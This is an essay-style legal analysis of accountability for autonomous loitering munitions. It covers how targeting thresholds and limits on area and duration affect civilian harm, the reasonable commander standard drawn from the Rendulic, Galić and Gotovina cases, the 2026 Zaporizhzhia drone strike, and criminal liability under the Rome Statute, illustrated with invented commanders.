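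Some critics conclude that commanders should not settle everything at launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, criticise a Dutch proposal under which commanders would exercise control during planning. They accept that this can work to some extent against targets planners already know and have mapped. It helps much less with targets a weapon comes across while loitering, because the conditions that justified the launch may change quickly and enemies try to surprise each other.

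Amoroso and Tamburrini would normally require a person to choose each target, possibly from a list that software suggests. States could agree on exceptions. In deserts or on the high seas, where civilians are absent, software could pick the target if a person approved the attack. Defensive systems such as the Phalanx could fire on their own while supervised by someone able to stop them. But Amoroso and Tamburrini would never allow a weapon to select and attack targets with no human involvement after launch, however strict its threshold. That rule would exclude the loitering munition from the jammed half of the valley.

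A better threshold would not easily address their reason for wanting approval even in a desert, which is that a person can check whether the people in a vehicle are out of the fight, for instance because they have surrendered. A munition might correctly give a tank a score of 0.99 while its crew stood beside it waving a white flag. Defenders of autonomous weapons can rightly reply that a long-range missile would not detect the flag either. But this comparison supports using the munition only where an army could justify using the missile, and the missile does not search a wide area for tanks for hours.

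### Limits on area, duration and number of strikes

A less drastic remedy is to limit how much the commander has to foresee. Trumbull cites the ICRC's proposal for legal limits on the duration, area and scale of autonomous weapons use. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS also called for a defined perimeter and a restriction to military objects.

No treaty imposes these limits yet, although 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding*, 2026). A commander can still impose the limits on her own launches if the weapon allows it. Each limit affects doubt in a different way.

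A smaller area gives the commander a better idea of what the munition will encounter, because her staff can check four square miles for buses and tractors far more thoroughly than 100. A shorter flight makes it less likely that what they find will change. A crude way to combine the two is to multiply the area by the time. Trumbull's weapon covers 2,400 square-mile-hours, while a munition that searches four square miles for two hours covers eight, or 1/300 as many.

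Narrowing the search area from 100 square miles to four may raise the share of wrong strikes if the four include a bus depot. The limit also works only if the munition can track its own position. Schmitt and Thurnher warn that jamming can disrupt the satellite signals that unmanned aircraft use to navigate, and they recommend a backup that works without those signals. Without a backup, a jammed munition could drift out of its search area or into the zone around a school.

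Limiting the number of strikes caps the damage but doesn't change the error rate. On the road where each strike has a 17% chance of hitting a bus, ten strikes have about an 84% chance of hitting at least one, assuming the errors are independent. A low limit is most useful if somebody checks the results before allowing more strikes. Munitions with the same software tend to make the same mistake, so if the first two hit tractors, a pause might keep the next eight from doing the same.

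All three limits make the weapon less useful. An army wants a loitering munition partly because it does not know where the enemy's vehicles are, and a munition confined to four square miles for two hours may find none. The commander can launch more munitions over several small areas, but her staff then have to check each area.

### Who may loosen a threshold

Schmitt and Thurnher write that, ideally, the commander could adjust the weapon's embedded values up or down to suit the circumstances. They do not discuss whether both adjustments should be equally easy. There is a good case for making a threshold harder to loosen than to tighten.

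If a patrol leader tightens the threshold unnecessarily, some enemy vehicles escape and her own side suffers, whereas loosening it unnecessarily harms civilians, who have no say in the setting. Loosening the threshold also adds the most doubtful attacks, and most of those added by the permissive setting in the invented test of 1,000 vehicles were wrong. A patrol leader under fire has strong reasons to want a looser setting and almost no time to think about those mistakes.

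An officer who can lower a weapon's minimum score could also undo the decisions of the people who approved it. Under the 2012 US directive, as Schmitt and Thurnher describe it, two under secretaries of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. If an officer could then lower the minimum score from 0.95 to 0.50 on a tablet, she would be using a weapon with quite different risks from the one they approved.

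On the other hand, the commander may be the only person who knows that the village is empty and that the vehicles ahead are firing at her. If she has to wait half an hour for headquarters to approve a looser setting, her soldiers may die because of a rule written for a busier road.

A reasonable compromise would be for headquarters to set a limit in advance on how permissive the threshold may be in each area. The patrol leader could tighten the threshold whenever she liked but loosen it only as far as that limit. Anything looser would need approval from whoever has the authority to accept the expected civilian harm. Nobody should be able to go beyond the most permissive threshold that testers have measured. The weapon should also record each change, who made it and when, because investigators may otherwise be unable to tell which threshold applied when it attacked.

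### When precautions require another weapon

Even when the threshold is well chosen, the commander must still choose the least harmful means that will do the job, which may be a different weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher regard this duty as the key to the controversy over autonomous weapons.

Suppose the brigade commander also has a remotely piloted drone whose crew rarely mistake a tractor for a tank. In the western half of the valley, where the radio link works, the drone is as likely to succeed as the munition and puts its crew at no significant risk, so the duty requires her to use it there. In the eastern half, enemy jamming would cut the link, so the drone is not a real alternative and the duty does not require her to use it.

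Choosing a different target may also reduce the danger to civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a commander who wants to cut off electricity to disrupt the enemy's communications. If attacking transmission lines would achieve this with less danger to civilians than attacking substations, she must attack the lines. The brigade commander wants to stop armoured vehicles from using the valley road. If engineers could block it at a narrow point with no houses nearby, nobody would have to distinguish tanks from tractors.

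The same duty can be a reason to use the autonomous weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that it may have more precise sensors than the available crewed aircraft, or carry non-lethal weapons that the aircraft lacks. It may also make better decisions than a person in very dangerous or fast-changing conditions. If the only alternative in the eastern half is to shell the road, the munition may well kill fewer farmers.

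The commander should make this comparison at the threshold she intends to use, and should treat the threshold as part of the choice of means. The strict setting, 0.95, misses half of the armoured vehicles, but she may be able to recover the lost military advantage by using more munitions. If the test rates hold and each search is independent, one search of the valley at 0.80 would hit about 4 of the 5 armoured vehicles and 6 of the 20 tractors. Three searches at 0.95 would also hit about 4 armoured vehicles, but only 2 tractors. If she has the munitions and time for three searches, 0.80 would be hard to justify.

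The searches will not be fully independent, because a tank the software missed under trees may still be there an hour later. Three searches would therefore probably find somewhat fewer than four armoured vehicles, and she would have to decide whether the difference matters to her mission. She also can't justify an attack just by showing that every other option was worse. If the munition would still hit too many tractors at its strictest setting, and she has nothing better, she has to let the armoured vehicles pass.

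## How a deployment decision is judged reasonable or unreasonable

If the brigade commander launches the munition and it kills a farmer on his tractor, her decision may be judged by an officer conducting an internal inquiry, a court martial or, occasionally, an international court. Whoever judges it will know that the munition hit a tractor, which she could not have known at launch. The reasonable commander standard requires them to set that knowledge aside and ask whether a reasonable commander, with the information she had or could have obtained, could have made the same decision. An unreasonable decision is not necessarily a crime, because a crime also requires a guilty state of mind.

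### Rendulic and Galić

Military lawyers often trace the standard to the case of Lothar Rendulic, who commanded a German army in Lapland in 1944. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reproduces the judgment. In September 1944 Finland made peace with the Soviet Union and gave the Germans 14 days to leave, which was not enough time. Rendulic's troops retreated towards Norway with Soviet forces in pursuit, and in October Germany recalled his four best divisions, about half his strength. He knew that Soviet troops could follow by land or come ashore behind him. In the Norwegian province of Finnmark, his army removed most of the population and destroyed the houses, bridges and ports. The Soviet pursuit turned out to be weaker than the Germans had expected.

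An American military tribunal in Nuremberg tried him for this destruction. In 1948 its judges acknowledged that one could well conclude in hindsight that the destruction had been unnecessary, but they held that they had to judge "the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". They acquitted him on this charge because he could honestly have concluded that the destruction was urgently necessary.

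The decision had to be honest, and the facts had to be capable of justifying it once the commander had considered "all the factors and existing possibilities". The judges noted that Rendulic could not easily have found out more, because extreme cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible.

The acquittal shocked Norwegians, because another court at Nuremberg had convicted Rendulic's superior, Alfred Jodl, on the same facts 500 days earlier. *The Inclusion of Finnmark's Devastation and Forced Evacuation Charge in Hostage*, a chapter in a book on the case, argues that the American judges did not consider all the available information. If so, the verdict may be doubtful even if the principle is right, because a court needs good evidence of how things appeared to a commander before it can judge him on that basis.

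The same judges were stricter with Wilhelm List, who had commanded German forces in occupied south-eastern Europe. Reports sent to his headquarters described the killing of thousands of innocent people in reprisals. The judges held that a commanding general cannot defend himself by saying he did not know what such reports contained. He must also ask for more when a report is plainly incomplete, and he cannot use his failure to do so as an excuse.

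The ruling on List concerned crimes committed in occupied territory and the generals who governed it, so it applies to a weapon's test results only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because a commander's staff prepare a weapon briefing for her use, just as List's subordinates sent him reports for his.

In the 2003 case against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) added a test that depends less on the commander's honesty. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. A commander who sincerely believes that her munition never mistakes tractors for tanks, but only because she never asked, is not reasonably well informed.

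*Galić* also shows why a court may acquit a commander whom an internal inquiry would criticise. When there was doubt about whether a victim was a civilian, the prosecution had to prove that a reasonable person in the circumstances could not have believed the victim was a combatant. An inquiry held only to decide whether the army should change its procedures can criticise a launch on much weaker evidence.

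### What she knew, had and should have asked for

Together, these rulings require an investigator to consider what the commander knew, what information was available to her, and what information she should have sought.

What she knew is mainly a matter of evidence. Her messages may mention tractors, or a staff officer may remember her asking about them. If the long briefing was on her desk, an investigator can reasonably treat her as knowing its contents, even if she says she never read it.

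She may not have seen all the information available to her. The full test results might have been a telephone call away at the procurement office, or a neighbouring brigade might have reported that the munition hit a tractor the week before. Whether she should have had this information depends on how much time she had and whether anything suggested it existed.

It is harder to decide what information she should have sought, because every briefing leaves something out. One practical test, from the judgment on List, is whether the gap was apparent from the report itself. "Approved, 99% accurate" fails that test because it leaves out what the 99% refers to. A long briefing with a 3 mistyped for a 9 in the tractor figures would pass, because nothing in it would prompt her to ask.

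Sometimes nobody has the information. The munition may never have been tested in rain, just as Rendulic could not get aerial reconnaissance. But Rendulic feared that a stronger army would catch him if he waited for better information. A commander who could wait for dry weather has less excuse for launching without test results. She also risks killing people, whereas the charge against Rendulic concerned property. If nobody knows how the munition performs in rain, that is usually a reason for her not to launch it then.

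### Gotovina and the 200 metres

One tribunal has tried to judge attacks by a weapon's margin of error. In August 1995 the Croatian army launched an offensive to retake the Krajina, a region controlled by Croatian Serbs. Its artillery shelled the towns of Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac. About 600 shells hit Knin on the first day and the army fired another 300 the next, according to SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal. The regional commander, Ante Gotovina, had ordered his units to put the towns "under artillery fire". The order could have meant the military targets inside the towns or the towns themselves.

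To find out which, the trial judges compared where shells had landed with the positions of known military targets, so they needed to know how far a properly aimed shell might miss. In its appeal judgment, the ICTY (2012) summarises what three witnesses told them.

| Witness | Weapon and distance | Error he described |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Konings, a Dutch artillery expert | 155 mm gun at 14.5 km | Up to 55 m in range from internal factors, plus 18 to 60 m for each external factor, such as wind |
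| Marko Rajčić, Gotovina's chief of artillery | 130 mm gun at 26 km | About 15 m along the axis and 70 to 75 m in distance |
| Andrew Leslie, a UN officer in Knin | 130 mm guns and rocket launchers | Within 400 m is acceptable for a first shot |

The trial judges did not adopt any of these figures. They decided that a shell landing within 200 metres of a military target had been aimed at that target, and they counted every impact farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. Those included impacts near a UN compound and a cemetery in Knin and near a health clinic in Obrovac. The judges also ruled out that the gunners had been firing at moving vehicles. They concluded that the army had shelled the four towns indiscriminately and driven out some 20,000 civilians. In April 2011 they convicted Gotovina and, as the ICRC casebook records, sentenced him to 24 years in prison.

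The appeals judges unanimously held in November 2012 that the trial judges had erred in deriving the 200-metre figure, according to the ICTY's *Judgement Summary*. No witness had suggested that figure, and the trial judges had not explained how they reached it. Konings had described a gun 14.5 kilometres from its target and said that errors grow with distance, but the Croatian weapons were 18 to 27 kilometres away wherever the trial judges had determined the distance. For Obrovac, they had determined neither the distance nor the type of weapon. They had also rejected Leslie's 400 metres partly because it was unclear whether he had considered factors such as wind, but their own figure did not account for those factors either.

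The following calculation is not the court's, but it shows how much depended on the missing explanation. Konings named four external factors: muzzle velocity, wind speed, air temperature and air density. If each added 60 metres in the same direction, a shell could miss by 295 metres (55 + 4 × 60). If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, and the usual way of combining them gives about 132 metres. Neither result is 200 metres, although both follow from the same testimony. They apply only at a range of 14.5 kilometres.

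The appeals judges disagreed about the consequences of the mistake. The majority thought that without a reliable margin of error, they could not rule out that every shell had been aimed at a lawful target. The gunners might also have been firing at vehicles, since a shell had hit a police car in Knin and Serb tanks and trucks had driven past the UN compound there. The remaining evidence was too weak to settle the question, because the artillery units' reports were sometimes incomplete or in code and many of the eyewitnesses knew little about artillery. *The International Criminal Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia* (2013) notes that the majority acquitted Gotovina and another general, Mladen Markač, on all counts, reversing a unanimous trial chamber.

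Judges Fausto Pocar and Carmel Agius dissented. SENSE reported that Pocar asked whether the majority thought the correct standard was 400 metres, 100 metres or zero. Agius objected that the majority had in effect made the margin of error unlimited, making it practically impossible to call any attack indiscriminate. Prosecutors claimed that some shells had landed 700 to 800 metres from any identified target. Gotovina's notice of appeal, published by the ICTY, claimed that only 5% of more than 1,205 shells had landed beyond the 200-metre limit. His lawyers later said that only 13 impacts would fall outside a 400-metre limit, and the prosecutors did not rebut this.

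Agius has a point, because at some distance from the target a miss stops being a believable explanation. A court can recognise that 800 metres is too far without knowing whether the limit is 200 or 400. But it would still need an expert to testify that these guns, at this range and in this weather, do not miss by 800 metres, and it would have to rule out moving targets.

### What this means for a stated error rate

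The appeals judges did not decide whether using a weapon with a particular margin of error would be lawful in a given place. *Gotovina* therefore does not prevent a court from considering a weapon's error rates, but the court would have to establish where the rates came from and whether they fit the attack. A court could not simply apply figures from tests on dry ground in daylight to a launch in the rain, just as it could not apply Konings's figures to guns 27 kilometres away. It also could not apply one overall rate to four towns with different traffic.

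Investigators can infer little about the commander's decision from a single wrong hit. If one engagement in ten is wrong in tests, some launches will hit tractors even when everybody has acted properly. A long run of errors is more informative. Suppose ten munitions attack ten vehicles, and six of these are tractors. If the stated rate of one in ten were correct and the errors were independent, the chance of six or more wrong hits would be about one in 7,000. The investigators can be fairly sure that the rate did not apply in that valley. They still don't know whether the testers made a mistake, the traffic had changed, or somebody had loosened the threshold, so they cannot yet blame the commander.

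The trial judges used the margin of error to infer where the gunners had aimed. Nobody aimed the munition at a particular vehicle, and its settings specify the class of targets. Judges can instead use its error rates to estimate how many tractors the commander should have expected it to hit. The rates are better suited to that use, because a rate measured before launch is part of what she knew or could have known.

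*Gotovina* could also discourage armies from measuring their weapons' error rates. The prosecutors had to prove their case, so the lack of good evidence about the guns helped the accused. Similarly, if an army never measured how often its munition attacks tractors, it would be harder to prove that a commander expected too many such attacks. But the duty to verify targets limits this advantage. If a commander launched a weapon with no known error rate in a place full of farm machinery, an investigator can criticise her for launching without knowing the rate, and doesn't need to prove what it was.

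### The questions Schmitt and Thurnher ask

Schmitt and Thurnher list questions that help decide whether a commander's choice to use an autonomous weapon was reasonable. This section applies them to the munition in the valley.

A deployment decision is judged partly on how many of the variables in the area the weapon could evaluate. The munition can assess the shape of a vehicle, but it cannot tell that the harvest has begun or that a farmer is driving. The commander has to account for whatever the software leaves out, for example by keeping the munition away from the fields.

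The relevant accuracy figures are those for the objects on that road, so the munition's poor results with tractors matter more than its perfect record with buses.

Whether a decision to deploy was reasonable depends partly on how static or dynamic the surroundings were. In the valley, rain was due at 14:00, so a two-hour flight starting at 11:00 would have been easier to defend than one starting at 13:00.

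*Were the programmed thresholds appropriate?* The procurement office's 0.80 suited the heavy fighting but not the harvest traffic.

Whether a deployment decision was reasonable depends partly on how much doubt there was and whether the settings allowed for it. At a threshold of 0.80, most attacks would probably hit tractors, so that setting did not allow for the doubt. At 0.95, one in five attacks would be expected to hit a tractor, and whether that is acceptable depends on how badly the army needed to stop the armoured vehicles.

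These are good questions, but they have no weights or passing score, so two investigators could give the same answers and still disagree about whether the launch was reasonable. They also concern how well the weapon suited the battlefield, and none directly addresses what the commander knew. A commander could be judged badly because the testers lied to her, or judged well because she was lucky. The questions are most useful when an investigator asks each one twice, once about the facts and once about what the commander knew or could have found out.

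### Three commanders

Suppose three colonels, Novak, Berg and Costa, each launch one of these munitions against armoured vehicles in farmland. Each munition instead hits a tractor and kills a farmer and his son.

| | Novak | Berg | Costa |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she knew | The full briefing, including the tractor results | "Approved, 99% accurate" | The full briefing |
| What else was available | Nothing important | The test results, one call away | Nothing important |
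| What she did | Launched at 0.80 over farms during the harvest | The same, with a day to prepare | Chose 0.95, an area without farms and a 30-minute flight, after a drone had checked the area |
| Judgement | Unreasonable | Unreasonable | Probably reasonable |

Novak knew that most of the munition's attacks would probably hit tractors, and that a stricter setting of 0.95 was available. She could defend the launch only by showing an extraordinary need, and even then she would have to explain why she did not use the stricter setting.

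Berg did not know about the risk to the tractors, so she is less to blame than Novak, who knew about it and accepted it. But a reasonably well-informed commander would not have launched on that briefing. Berg could see tractors in the drone footage, and she had a day to ask how the munition behaved near farms. The experts' approval of the munition did not tell her that, though her lawyer could argue that officers have to trust experts.

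In Costa's case, a farmer drove a tractor out of a barn that the drone could not see into. At 0.95 the munition would have attacked one of the 30 tractors in the tests, so the chance that it would attack his was about 3%, though with so few tractors tested the real rate could be as high as about 15%. Costa had also made it less likely that the munition would encounter a tractor at all. If stopping the armoured vehicles mattered enough to justify the small remaining risk, her decision was reasonable, and the deaths do not change that. The judgement would be harder if the footage had shown fresh tracks leading into the barn and nobody had looked at them.

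A patrol leader under fire might launch with only Berg's information and still act reasonably, because she has two minutes and nobody to call. The headquarters that gave her the munition months earlier with a two-line briefing does not have that excuse.

Novak's decision would have been just as bad if her munition had hit a tank. At her setting, it would hit one about four times in ten, and probably nobody would investigate. An army that examines only launches that go wrong will therefore miss many bad decisions, and will mostly investigate officers who were both careless and unlucky. It could avoid this by also reviewing a random sample of launches that seemed to go well.

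### Missing practice and hindsight

Critics can object that nobody yet knows what a reasonable commander does with an autonomous weapon. Courts normally learn what is reasonable from other officers. During the *Gotovina* appeal, SENSE reported, a group of outside experts complained that military practice had never included a 200-metre limit and that no commander can guarantee the perfect execution of even a lawful plan. They could draw on a long history of artillery use. But few officers have launched loitering munitions that choose their own targets, so an expert witness might only be able to say what she would have done herself.

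The objection is weaker for commanders like Berg, because officers have long had to read reports, ask about obvious gaps and find out who is in the area, and none of this depends on how the munition recognises a tank. It is stronger on new questions, such as how many trials in the rain are enough before launching in the rain. Until armies have more experience, courts should criticise only clear failures on such questions. They should also not treat a practice, such as launching on a two-line briefing, as reasonable just because most officers come to follow it.

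Hindsight can bias investigators even when the standard is clear. Once they know that a tractor came out of the barn, the barn looks like an obvious danger, though Costa's staff may have checked 50 other buildings that morning. Under the Rendulic ruling, investigators must ignore the outcome, but they may not be able to. An inquiry could instead give the pre-launch file to officers who do not know what happened and ask whether they would have launched. It could also mix in files from launches that went well. If nearly all the officers would have launched, the investigators should hesitate to call the decision unreasonable.

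Hindsight can also bias the commander's account in her favour. Berg may remember worrying about tractors and deciding that the armoured vehicles were worth the risk, when she thought about neither. A note written before launch is better evidence of her reasoning than her memory or the investigators' reconstruction.

### A hundred reasonable launches

A risk that seems small for one launch becomes large when an army makes many launches. This table shows the chance of at least one false engagement, assuming each launch carries the same independent risk.

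| Launches | At a 1% risk each | At a 5% risk each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

If one launch does enough good to justify a 5% risk of a false engagement, then a hundred similar launches are reasonable too. They will almost certainly produce a false engagement, and probably about five, but they will also destroy many more armoured vehicles than a single launch does. If the near certainty of a mistake were enough to condemn them all, the law would also forbid artillery, because an army that fires enough shells will eventually kill civilians by mistake.

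Repetition does change what is reasonable in other ways, because once headquarters receives reports of false engagements, later commanders have information that earlier ones lacked. Under the ruling on List, failing to read the reports would not excuse them. If the first ten launches hit three tractors, the commander of the eleventh cannot reasonably rely on a stated risk of 1%.

More precautions also become feasible when an army plans many launches. Collecting pictures of local tractors and retraining the software might take a month, which would be too long to delay a single urgent attack. But if the army plans a hundred launches over a year, that month's work could prevent most of the errors, and skipping it would be hard to justify.

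Someone also has to consider the total civilian harm from all strikes. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, notes that armed forces assess proportionality strike by strike. She asks whether the law has fallen behind if an army carries out 1,000 individually lawful strikes in a day and kills thousands of civilians. The United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of their 2026 war with Iran.

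Hehir's example does not prove that any of those strikes was unlawful, and counting the deaths without the military gains would be misleading. But she is right that the commander of a single launch cannot see the total. The general who orders or permits a hundred launches can, so an investigator should judge the general's decision separately, using the expected harm from all hundred. The general cannot defend that decision by pointing out that each launch carried only a 5% risk.

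### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, including a 19-year-old student. Digital Trends, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reported that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station, where its software would choose what to attack, most likely propane tanks. The drone exploded nearby without reaching the tanks. Investigators found an Nvidia computer in the drone, and Ukrainian officials said they could tell from its code which types of object the software could recognise. An expert told the *Times* that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with this kind of self-targeting AI killing civilians.

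Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, adds that the drone had no link to an operator, failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. He says the operators programmed it to destroy the propane tanks, whereas Digital Trends says the software chose them. This difference affects how the decision is judged, because operators who named only the station would have relied on the software to find something there that they could lawfully attack, instead of making the main judgement about the target themselves by choosing the tanks.

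Applying the questions of Schmitt and Thurnher mostly shows how little is public.

| Question | What the two accounts report | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Variables the drone could evaluate | Certain types of object | Whether it could detect people or avoid buildings |
| Accuracy | It failed to reach its target once | How often it failed in tests, if anyone tested it |
| Surroundings | A petrol station, with civilians sheltering nearby | Whether the operators knew or could have known about the people |
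| Thresholds | Nothing | What setting the drone used and who chose it |
| Doubt | Nothing | Whether the station supplied the Russian army's enemy, and what the operators knew about that |

The drone may have caused the deaths by hitting a building on its way to the tanks, rather than through a false engagement. In that case, its software may have identified the tanks correctly, and a stricter doubt threshold would not have saved anyone. This is an inference from the report that the drone failed to clear a building. Neither account explains why it exploded where it did, and it could also have turned towards something it mistook for a tank.

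The operators' decision might have been unreasonable even if the software worked well. Petrol stations normally serve civilians, so the operators needed information that this one was contributing to Ukraine's military effort. They also had to expect people nearby and consider what would happen if the drone fell short in a city. An investigator would ask the same questions about an ordinary missile. Because the drone was autonomous, the investigator would also ask what the operators knew about its ability to find and reach its target. Nobody outside Russia appears to know the answer.

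### The records an investigator needs

If the Russian unit kept files, an investigator with access to them could probably settle most of these unknowns. The useful records for the loitering munition would be the following.

| Record | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| The briefing and messages the commander received, with times | What she knew |
| The test report for the same software version and setting | What she could have known |
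| The threshold, target class, search area and time limit, with every change and who made it | Whether the settings suited the place, and who chose them |
| Intelligence and weather reports up to the launch | What a reasonable commander would have expected |
| Images, confidence scores and positions during the flight | Why the munition attacked the tractor |
| The state of the radio link and any attempt to recall the munition | Whether somebody could have stopped the attack |

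The images should include vehicles the munition did not attack. If it left 19 tractors alone and attacked one that scored 0.81, the threshold was barely strict enough to spare the others. If that tractor scored 0.99, raising the threshold to 0.95 would not have prevented the attack, so the commander's choice of setting made no difference to it.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when a drone flies without a link behind enemy lines, nobody can verify afterwards what it saw or targeted. That is true if it recorded nothing or if no recording survived. In Zaporizhzhia the computer survived, but the Ukrainians have it, so the Russian army may know less about the flight than they do. A munition could send its images and scores home whenever it had a link, or carry a small protected recorder. But a recorder adds weight, and the enemy might find it and learn how to fool the software.

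The records made before launch don't have this problem, because they stay on the ground. An army can keep an exact copy of the software and settings for each launch at almost no cost. Investigators could run the copy on pictures of the tractor that the munition hit. This would only approximate what happened, since the pictures wouldn't have the same light or angle, and it would not work if the software had changed itself in flight. But it could show whether the munition regularly misclassifies that kind of tractor as an armoured vehicle.

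Little public information exists about what records armed forces keep. The 2012 US directive required autonomous weapons to give operators "traceable feedback on system status", according to Schmitt and Thurnher, but an operator can receive feedback without anyone storing it. American test plans must document a system's accuracy and limits, which preserves evidence about the weapon but not about a particular launch. When asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly used AI and killed civilians, the US defense department said it was impossible to determine whether AI had been used, Hehir writes. An army that cannot establish whether AI was used is unlikely to be able to say which threshold applied.

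In *Gotovina*, the judges could not tell from the incomplete and coded artillery reports what the gunners had been aiming at, so they gave the accused the benefit of the doubt. That is right in a criminal trial, but an internal inquiry does not have to treat a missing record the same way. If the rules required Berg's headquarters to save the munition's settings and it didn't, the inquiry can criticise that failure without proving what the settings were.

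## Who is responsible when the commander did not know

An inquiry can find that Colonel Berg acted unreasonably in launching her munition without finding that she committed a war crime. To convict her, a court would also have to establish her state of mind, and she believed that the munition would attack armoured vehicles. Whether it could convict her would then depend largely on why she did not know about the tractors.

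Berg could have telephoned the testers but did not, whereas Colonel Costa had no way to find out about the tractor in the barn. Suppose a third colonel, Dahl, received the long briefing but read only about the range and the warhead before signing the launch order, and her munition also killed a farmer and his son.

### Intent, knowledge and honest mistakes

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people under the Rome Statute, a 1998 treaty. Article 30, *Mental element*, makes people criminally responsible only if they acted with intent and knowledge, unless another provision sets a different standard. A commander intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". She has knowledge if she is aware of a circumstance, such as that the target is a tractor, or aware that a consequence will occur in that way.

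A prosecutor would probably first consider charging Berg with intentionally directing an attack against civilians, but he meant to attack tanks. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute (*Mistake of fact or mistake of law*), a mistake about the facts excuses a person only if it negates the mental element of the crime. Berg's mistake does, and the article does not require it to be reasonable. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the law professor Kevin Jon Heller gives the example of a soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance because he genuinely believes it is an enemy tank. The soldier has not committed a war crime, even if his belief was grossly negligent.

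Judges do not have to accept a commander's claim that a mistake was honest, and they will find the claim harder to believe if the mistake was very careless. Dahl can say that she never read the tractor figures, but they were on her desk, and the judges may conclude that she did read them. If they believe her, Article 30 protects her, because she was not aware of what the figures showed.

Berg and Dahl can therefore break the law of armed conflict without committing a war crime. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I required them to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and they failed to do so, regardless of what they believed. Their armies can discipline them for that failure, and national law may make neglect of duty an offence.

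### Recklessness

Some courts have accepted recklessness, a less demanding mental state. Additional Protocol I makes certain attacks on civilians grave breaches if the attacker acted "wilfully", and the trial judges in *Galić* read that word as including recklessness but not negligence. For killing, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal required intent or recklessness and did not accept gross negligence, according to the Case Matrix Network, a legal information service.

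Judges at the ICC have disagreed about whether Article 30 covers a similar standard, *dolus eventualis*, which roughly means foreseeing that something may happen and accepting it. Badar (2009), in *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute*, recounts that pre-trial judges in the *Lubanga* case held in 2007 that it did, but that the same chamber avoided relying on *dolus eventualis* in another case in 2008. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, cite the 2012 trial judgment in *Lubanga* as authority that recklessness is not enough. A commander who is guilty under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard could therefore be innocent under the ICC's.

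Berg had seen tractors in the drone footage. If she realized the munition might attack one and launched it anyway, she may have been reckless. If she never considered that risk, she was only negligent. An officer who never thinks about the farmers is therefore safer from prosecution than one who worries about them and goes ahead.

### Accepting a stated error rate

Colonel Novak knew from the full briefing that about six attacks in ten would probably hit a tractor, though she hoped hers would hit a tank. Under Article 30, a prosecutor would have to show that she was aware a tractor would be hit in the ordinary course of events. With one munition, a 60% chance probably falls short, because Heller describes the required knowledge as awareness that a war crime is virtually certain. If she had sent ten munitions and their errors were independent, the chance of hitting at least one tractor would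 have been above 99.9%, and the prosecutor's case would have been much stronger.

However, near certainty of a false engagement over many launches cannot by itself establish intent, because even a hundred reasonable launches can be almost certain to include one. If it did, a general would become a criminal in any long war if his army had measured its weapons' errors, but not if it had measured nothing. A court would do better to ask whether the commander knew that the munition could hardly distinguish tanks from tractors on that road. If she did, sending ten of them comes close to attacking whatever is driving there.

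Recklessness usually means consciously taking an unjustified risk. A surgeon who performs an operation knowing that 3% of patients die in it is not reckless if the patient needs it. Costa accepted a similar risk that the munition would attack a tractor if it met one, after doing what she could to keep it away from them, so she was not reckless either. Novak probably was, because she could have used the stricter setting and did not.

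| Commander | Broke the duty to take precautions? | Intent and knowledge? | Recklessness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak, who knew the figures | Yes | Doubtful for one munition, arguable for ten | Probably |
| Dahl, who did not read them | Yes | Only if the judges conclude that she knew | Only if she was aware of a risk |
| Berg, who did not ask for them | Yes | No | Only if the danger to tractors occurred to her |
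| Costa, who could not have known about the barn | Probably not | No | No |

Novak is in more legal danger than Berg partly because her staff briefed her properly. An officer who understands this might prefer the two-line briefing, unless the law also punishes commanders for what they should have known.

### Command responsibility

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent, repress or report them. Buchan and Tsagourias describe "should have known" as a standard of negligence. The Yugoslavia tribunal required somewhat more, namely that the commander had information that put her on notice.

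Dahl had that information on her desk. Berg had little beyond the drone footage, but the ICC's pre-trial judges have read "should have known" as a duty to find out. Costa would not be held responsible under either test.

But Article 28 concerns crimes by subordinates. The operator who launched Berg's munition also believed that it would attack armoured vehicles, so she committed no crime that Berg could have prevented. As Heller points out, a commander cannot be responsible under Article 28 when all her subordinates made an honest mistake.

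Buchan and Tsagourias propose treating the weapon as the commander's subordinate. They write about cyber weapons, software that finds and attacks targets in computer networks. A commander can give such a weapon orders, monitor it, replace it and withdraw it, much as she can a soldier. Not understanding the technology would not excuse her. If she failed to install an available update that better distinguished civilian networks from military ones, a court could find that she should have known the old version was more likely to attack civilians. They would clear a commander who assessed the information reasonably but reached the wrong conclusion. Applied to the munition, their proposal would probably make Berg responsible but not Costa.

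That result is attractive, but it depends on the munition having committed a crime. A war crime requires a guilty mind, and Heller counts Buchan and Tsagourias among a small group of scholars who think a weapon can have one. The munition's software calculated a score for a tractor and had no intent. A court that ignored this would in effect create a new offence of negligently deploying a weapon. States could create that offence openly and decide how careless a commander must be to go to prison.

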